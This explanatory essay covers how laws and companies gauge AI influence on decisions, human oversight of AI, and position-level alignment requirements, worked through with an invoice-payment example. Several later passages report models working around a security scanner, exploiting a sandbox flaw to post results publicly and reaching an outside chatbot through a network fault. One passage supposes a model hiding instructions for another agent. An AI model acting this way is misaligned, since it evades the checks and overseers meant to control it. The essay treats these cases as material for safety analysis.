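US rules also consider how much an AI system influences a decision. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats a federal agency's AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The output does not have to be the only basis, so the AI can still be high-impact when an official also reads the file.

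New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of a tool that substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies solely on its score or ranking, gives that score or ranking more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

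Formal weights can hide how much a score matters. Suppose an employer averages an AI score, an interview mark and a written test mark, each out of 100. The AI score has no more weight than the others, so it does not meet the condition about weight. But if the AI scores range from 20 to 90, while the interview and test marks all fall between 68 and 72, the AI score can change an applicant's average by 23 points and the other two together by less than 3. The AI score then almost completely determines the ranking, despite having only a third of the weight.

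Employers also decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Many of the others may not use such tools, or may have concluded that theirs have too little influence for the law to apply. The law is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that are breaking it.

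California's privacy regulator took a different approach in rules it adopted in 2025. The rules cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves every payment with one click would not qualify, because the person must review the output. However, a person can meet all three conditions and still miss most of the errors.

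### Criticisms

None of these tests sets a numerical threshold. A provider has to judge whether an output "materially influences" a decision, a lender whether it "draws strongly" on a score, and an agency whether AI is "a principal basis". Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because a fixed threshold would be easy to evade. If the law covered scores that decide at least 50% of cases, an employer could arrange for the score to decide 49%. But vagueness favours companies willing to interpret the rules in their own favour, especially where they classify their own systems.

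Influence also only partly indicates how much harm a system will do. It resembles the escape share, since a person who relies heavily on a system will stop few of its failures, but it does not measure how often the system fails or whether anyone can reverse the result. An accurate score that nobody questions may do less damage than an inaccurate one that people question half the time. The law may still have good reason to cover the accurate score, because an applicant can want an explanation or an appeal even when the decision is correct.

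A system can also do serious harm from a position that looks remote from the decision. The European Commission would exempt a system that organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. Suppose the system fails to recognise a foreign accounting qualification that five of the 200 applicants hold. When the recruiter searches for qualified accountants, those five do not appear, and nothing on the screen shows that anyone is missing. The system has made no recommendation, so the recruiter has nothing to reject. If the system misses this qualification every time, it excludes the people who hold it from every vacancy.

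In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green raises a broader objection to the law's reliance on human oversight. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to perform the oversight these policies assign them. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they do overrule it, they may do so in the wrong cases.

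Green also objects that such policies can make matters worse. An agency that would hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm may go ahead because an official will review each result. When the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the official, who had little control over the algorithm's design or the time available for review.

The draft EU guidelines avoid part of this problem, because a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules just by adding a reviewer. But human oversight is one of the main safeguards for high-risk systems. The Act requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. Such awareness does not seem to be enough, since explicit explanations and warnings often failed to protect the clinicians and writers in the experiments on advice and drafting.

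Green's argument applies less well where a person can easily verify the output, as a recruiter can with a licence number. It is much stronger for a prediction that an applicant will perform well in two years, because nobody can check that on the day of the decision. A single oversight rule for both tasks would probably require too much review of licence numbers or rely too heavily on review of performance predictions.

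Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. A private employer could gather the same kind of evidence by giving recruiters old applications, some with scores it knows to be wrong, and counting how many of those scores they correct. If they corrected only 3 of 20, the employer would know before any real applicant applied that the recruiters' approval offered little protection.

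## Should alignment requirements be set for each position?

An employer can test how well its recruiters supervise a hiring model by planting wrong scores among old applications. The invoice company could test its clerk the same way, but it would still have to decide what to require of the model. A *model-level requirement* is a standard the model must meet wherever anyone uses it, such as never recording a delivery check it did not make. A *position-level requirement* applies only when the model holds a particular position. For example, a payment limit makes sense for a model that pays suppliers but not for one that only gives advice.

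The case for position-level requirements rests on three premises: a failure does more harm in some positions than in others, testing a model on its own does not establish how it will behave in a particular deployment, and nobody has the resources to test every use as thoroughly as the most dangerous one. The invoice calculation illustrated the first, but the other two need more support.

### Behaviour depends on more than the model

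Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system, B, as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffolding around the model, such as its instructions, memory, tools and screen layout. C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what work, and under whose supervision. A deployment position combines parts of S and C, because the tools determine whether the model can pay a supplier and the supervision determines who can stop the payment.

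Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One hospital's system returns the model's first answer, while the other's makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but no test of the weights alone can tell them apart because both use the same weights.

This proves only that behaviour depends on more than the weights, not how much the other factors matter. If a model paid every forged invoice regardless of its instructions, one test would be enough to reject it.

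To find out, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave 15 questions about medicine, law and technology to three models under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders who did not know which instructions had produced each transcript scored it from 0 to 2 on several properties. One was verification support, meaning how far the answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. These are the average scores on the 12 questions that left out important information:

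| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Give uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The instructions about checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama did best with no special instructions, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A company that tuned its instructions on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o to save money would lose the whole benefit without changing a word of the instructions.

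The experiment is small, and GPT-4o is now an old model. No user tried to check anything, so the scores measure what the answers contained, not whether they helped. The experiment also varied only the scaffolding. Chappidi and colleagues came closer to varying the position by giving language models different roles in real diagnostic cases. They too found that the choice of role can change both the output and the decision.

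Vishwarupe and colleagues add that evidence from one level gives only an upper bound for claims about a more realistic level, but their own results contradict this. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot without scaffolding and 2.00 with better instructions. Tests of a bare model can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

### What benchmarks leave out

Better tests might close this gap, but the common ones measure little of what matters in a workflow. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited ten influential benchmarks and one that tests AI judges for eight properties. None tested whether the output helps a user verify it. Only one, a test of agents that use tools under company policies, earned even partial credit for testing whether users can steer how the model works. Five further benchmarks had the same two shortcomings.

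For the invoice company, a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong measures something close to the failure rate. Verification support affects the escape share, because a clerk is more likely to catch a bad recommendation if it cites the record it relies on. A model could therefore get the highest score on every benchmark in the audit even if no one has measured how easily a clerk can catch its mistakes.

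Four of the benchmarks examine longer interactions, but each tests something different. One tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about its user, for example, and another tests whether it asks for clarification. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million real conversations, scores only a single response to each task.

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that 11 benchmarks are too few by pointing to the five extra ones. They concede that their list of properties comes from research on human-computer interaction and that other researchers would have found other gaps. Another objection is that companies already measure their deployed systems. But those measurements usually track clicks, speed and completed tasks, and the clerk would approve more payments per hour by not reading them.

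The most serious objection is that only tests of models allow fair comparisons, because every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving all models the same scaffolding. This would help buyers choose a model, but they would still have to test it with their own instructions, tools and clerk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that safety questions are meaningless without a context, so work on the model alone is unlikely to succeed. They were mainly concerned with misuse. For example, a supplier and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a polite note announcing a new bank account, because the fraudster can leave out anything that would reveal the fraud.

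Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, especially for alignment. A model should not record a delivery check it never made, whatever the context. But whether it should send a payment to a supplier's new account depends on the context, including whether anyone has phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

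### Where the effort does most good

Suppose a company has four offices that each handle 100,000 invoices a year, with the model in a different position in each. The yearly losses, as calculated earlier, are 125,000 euros for advising, 175,000 for drafting, 400,000 for acting, and 250,000 for checking with shared blind spots. An engineer has four weeks to spend on safeguards, and each week spent on an office removes 20% of its remaining loss.

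Spending one week on each position saves 190,000 euros, while spending three weeks on the acting model and one on the checker saves about 245,000. The first week on the acting model saves 80,000 euros, and even the third saves 51,000, twice what a week on the adviser would save.

But if the developer could make the model fail 20% less often in every position, that would also save 190,000 euros, more than any one week of the engineer's work. So the economic argument for setting requirements for each position is strongest when improvements to a model do not carry over from one position to another. The evidence on whether they carry over is mixed. Safety training on chats corrected one model's behavior only in chat-like tests, while training older Claude models to give ethical advice also improved their own conduct.

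### Objections to separate requirements

A company can use copies of one general-purpose model in all four positions at once and give each copy different access. The copy that advises has no bank login, so it cannot pay anyone. Restricting access limits the consequences of a failure but does not make failures less frequent, because every copy has any slant the model acquired in training. Access requirements can therefore vary by position, but a requirement of honesty has to apply to the model itself.

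A model's position can also change over time, so a requirement written for a model that drafts may end up applying to one that in effect acts. To account for this, the company can base the requirement on how many planted errors the clerk catches rather than on the clerk's job description. It has to keep measuring this for as long as it uses the model, which makes position-level requirements more expensive than they look.

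Uses that are acceptable separately can also combine badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session.

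In the accounts office, one copy of the model might advise a clerk that a new account is genuine, and a second copy might then check and approve the payment. If the clerk stops half of the bad advice and the checking copy independently stops half of what remains, 25 failures in 100 get through. If the checking copy repeats the first copy's mistakes, it stops none of them and 50 get through. The company could assess linked uses together, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for systems that jointly influence a decision. Ten uses of a model allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, which is too many to assess, but the company can concentrate on those where one copy's output reaches another.

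The hardest objection to answer is that a model deliberately working against its instructions has a reason to misbehave in positions where requirements are looser. The report formatter, for example, could hide an instruction for the payment agent. The company should therefore grade each position by everything its output can reach, but people may overlook some of what it can reach. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model searched for an hour until it found a weakness in its sandbox that let it post results publicly, while earlier models had given up. This is a good reason to apply some requirements to every position, such as monitoring every copy of the model.

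Finally, developers often can't see where their customers place a model. Anthropic could estimate from its own records how many actions had a human in the loop, but it could not tell whether that person read anything. The natural division is to make the developer responsible for the model and the customer responsible for the position they put it in. A large bank could design its own tests for that position, but a company with one accounts clerk probably could not, and would need ready-made tests from the developer or its accounting software supplier.

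### Three ways to set the standard

A regulator or company could set one standard for all uses, a separate standard for each position, or a common minimum with added requirements that depend on the position. Suppose the invoice company accepts an expected loss of 50,000 euros a year and changes only the model. The loss formulas then give the highest failure rate the company can allow in each position. The test sizes below come from the earlier 3/n limit for runs without a failure.

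| Position | Highest rate allowed | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | 1 invoice in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Draft | 1 invoice in 3,500 | 10,500 |
| Act | 1 invoice in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Check | 1 faulty payment in 10 | 30 |

A single standard for all positions is simple, and nobody can evade it by describing an acting model as an adviser. But if the company sets it at one failure in 8,000 invoices, it has to reject an adviser that fails once in 5,000 and whose failures would cost only 25,000 euros a year. If it sets the standard at one in 2,500, it accepts an acting model whose failures cost 160,000 euros a year. Neither standard can be applied to the checker, because its failure rate is measured per faulty payment, not per invoice.

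*Separate standards* avoid both mistakes. Setting them also makes it clear that a checker needs far fewer tests, although the 30 planted faults have to resemble the faults that will really occur, and nobody can plant a type of fraud that has not yet been invented. But with separate standards, nobody is responsible for what the positions have in common. Four teams could each approve the model for their own use without any of them testing whether it lies about finished work.

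*A common minimum with additions* requires every model to be honest and respect permissions, then adds reviewers, limits and delays according to the position. It requires more administration than either alternative, and people will disagree about what belongs in the minimum. But it addresses the objections about shared slants and weak positions better than separate standards do, without holding an adviser to the standard of a payment agent. The military's software matrix has no common minimum.

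### A specification for the accounts office

The minimum could require that the model fail on fewer than one invoice in a thousand, never record work it did not do, and never try to get around a permission. The developer would supply results from tests in which the model used tools as well as answered questions. The company would also test the model on 3,000 of its own old invoices, for which it knows the right payment, using the instructions and tools of each intended position but no live connection to the bank.

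If the model makes no mistakes on these, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. The test is strict because it counts misread digits as well as alignment failures, and because a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has only a 5% chance of passing. It can still miss deliberate misconduct if the model recognises the test.

The additions then have to keep the loss in each position below 50,000 euros at that failure rate:

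| Position | What the company must show | Evidence that counts | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The clerk rejects at least 80% of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations planted among real ones | The clerk gets less time per invoice, or software starts to follow the advice automatically |
| Draft | The clerk stops at least 80% of wrong drafts | Wrong drafts planted in the queue, which the bank is set to block | The number of drafts per hour rises, or the clerk misses more planted errors |
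| Check | The model misses at most 10% of faulty payments and holds at most 0.1% of good ones | Planted faults, including some made by the drafting model | Either the drafting or the checking model changes |
| Act | The model can pay at most 500 euros per invoice, and only to accounts that suppliers have confirmed | Attempts to break each limit using the model's own access | Anyone raises a limit or gives the model a new tool |

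The 80% figure comes from the loss formula. With 100 failures a year, half of them reversible and each costing 5,000 euros, the loss is 250,000 × f, so f can be at most 0.2. In the earlier example, the clerk rejected only 50% of bad advice and 30% of bad drafts, so neither use would pass. The company would have to give the clerk more time or have the clerk enter each account number from the supplier's file.

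Small tests can show whether this worked. If the clerk stops 14 of 14 planted errors, or 21 of 22, the company can be about 95% confident that the clerk's true rate of stopping errors is at least 80%. If the clerk stops 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Changing a position is often easier than showing that a model is safe enough for it. The payment limit is the main safeguard for the acting model because it caps the yearly loss at 40,000 euros. Without the limit, the company would need a much better model and 24,000 clean tests to show that the model was good enough.

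A company that uses the model in several positions should divide the 50,000 euros among those positions. Otherwise the company could raise its permitted loss by splitting one job into four.

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a template for reporting such results, with six rows for the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interaction with users, the scaffolding, the context, and the exact configurations that the claim covers. For drafting, the company might report that a clerk with one minute per payment stopped 21 of 22 planted errors when using this version of the model with these instructions and this approval screen. If the company planted no errors in foreign invoices, it would write "not measured" for those. A company could still fill in the template dishonestly, but a reader could see at once if a claim about a whole deployment rested only on tests of the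 model.

Some changes are too gradual to trigger a review, such as a clerk becoming slightly less careful every month, so reviews on fixed dates help catch them. OpenAI's framework for complying with European and Californian law combines triggered and scheduled reviews. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must update the framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and must review it at least once every 12 months.

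### What laboratories require

The clearest example of staged requirements at an AI laboratory is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

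| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | With the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | With the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI applies its strictest containment during research, when a model has the fewest users, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The model has not finished its safety training by then, and researchers may run it at a larger scale than any customer would. In one case they had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem.

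Monitoring applies at every stage, much like a common minimum requirement. An incident in September 2026 showed that detecting a problem doesn't immediately stop it. A research agent used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

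Limited use by staff can reveal failures that earlier tests missed, as it did in 2026 with the model that escaped its sandbox to post results. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But even limited use had an irreversible consequence. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record attempts cited it.

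A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The stated goal is safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI does not yet have full safety cases.

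OpenAI also sets requirements by capability. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it. These requirements apply to the model as a whole, but its capability determines how early they begin.

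None of this closely matches the four positions. OpenAI's stages depend on who uses the model and what it can access, so one release decision covers both a customer who asks the model for advice about invoices and one who lets it pay the invoices. One OpenAI rule does depend on position. Staff who use its programming agent, Codex, must generally turn on a reviewer that judges risky actions and sends them back to the user. Customers have to write most such rules themselves.

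In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), AI companies gave different answers about whether outside experts had tested their models before or after broad use by staff. One said that all the outside tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness came before broad staff use, and another said that its outside tests finished only afterwards. The answers predate the incidents of 2026, so practice may have changed. Anthropic's risk report contains separate arguments for models used by staff and models used by customers, but METR agreed with it mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

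### Requirements tied to autonomy

Requirements could also depend on how independently an agent works. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and suggest certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run. An outside body could issue one certificate for all of an agent's customers, and a small company would find reading it much easier than designing its own tests.

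An agent's level of autonomy is only a rough guide to the possible loss, though. An agent that searches public price lists overnight and one that pays suppliers can both run at the level where the user only observes. A useful certificate would therefore have to list the agent's tools and limits as well as its level. Like the older scales of automation, this scale has no obvious place for a model that checks work.

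A certificate would also describe only the model's position on paper, unless the issuer tested the people involved. For example, if a certificate allowed the invoice model to run only with a user who approves its actions, a clerk who clicks through 240 payments in an hour would meet the condition.
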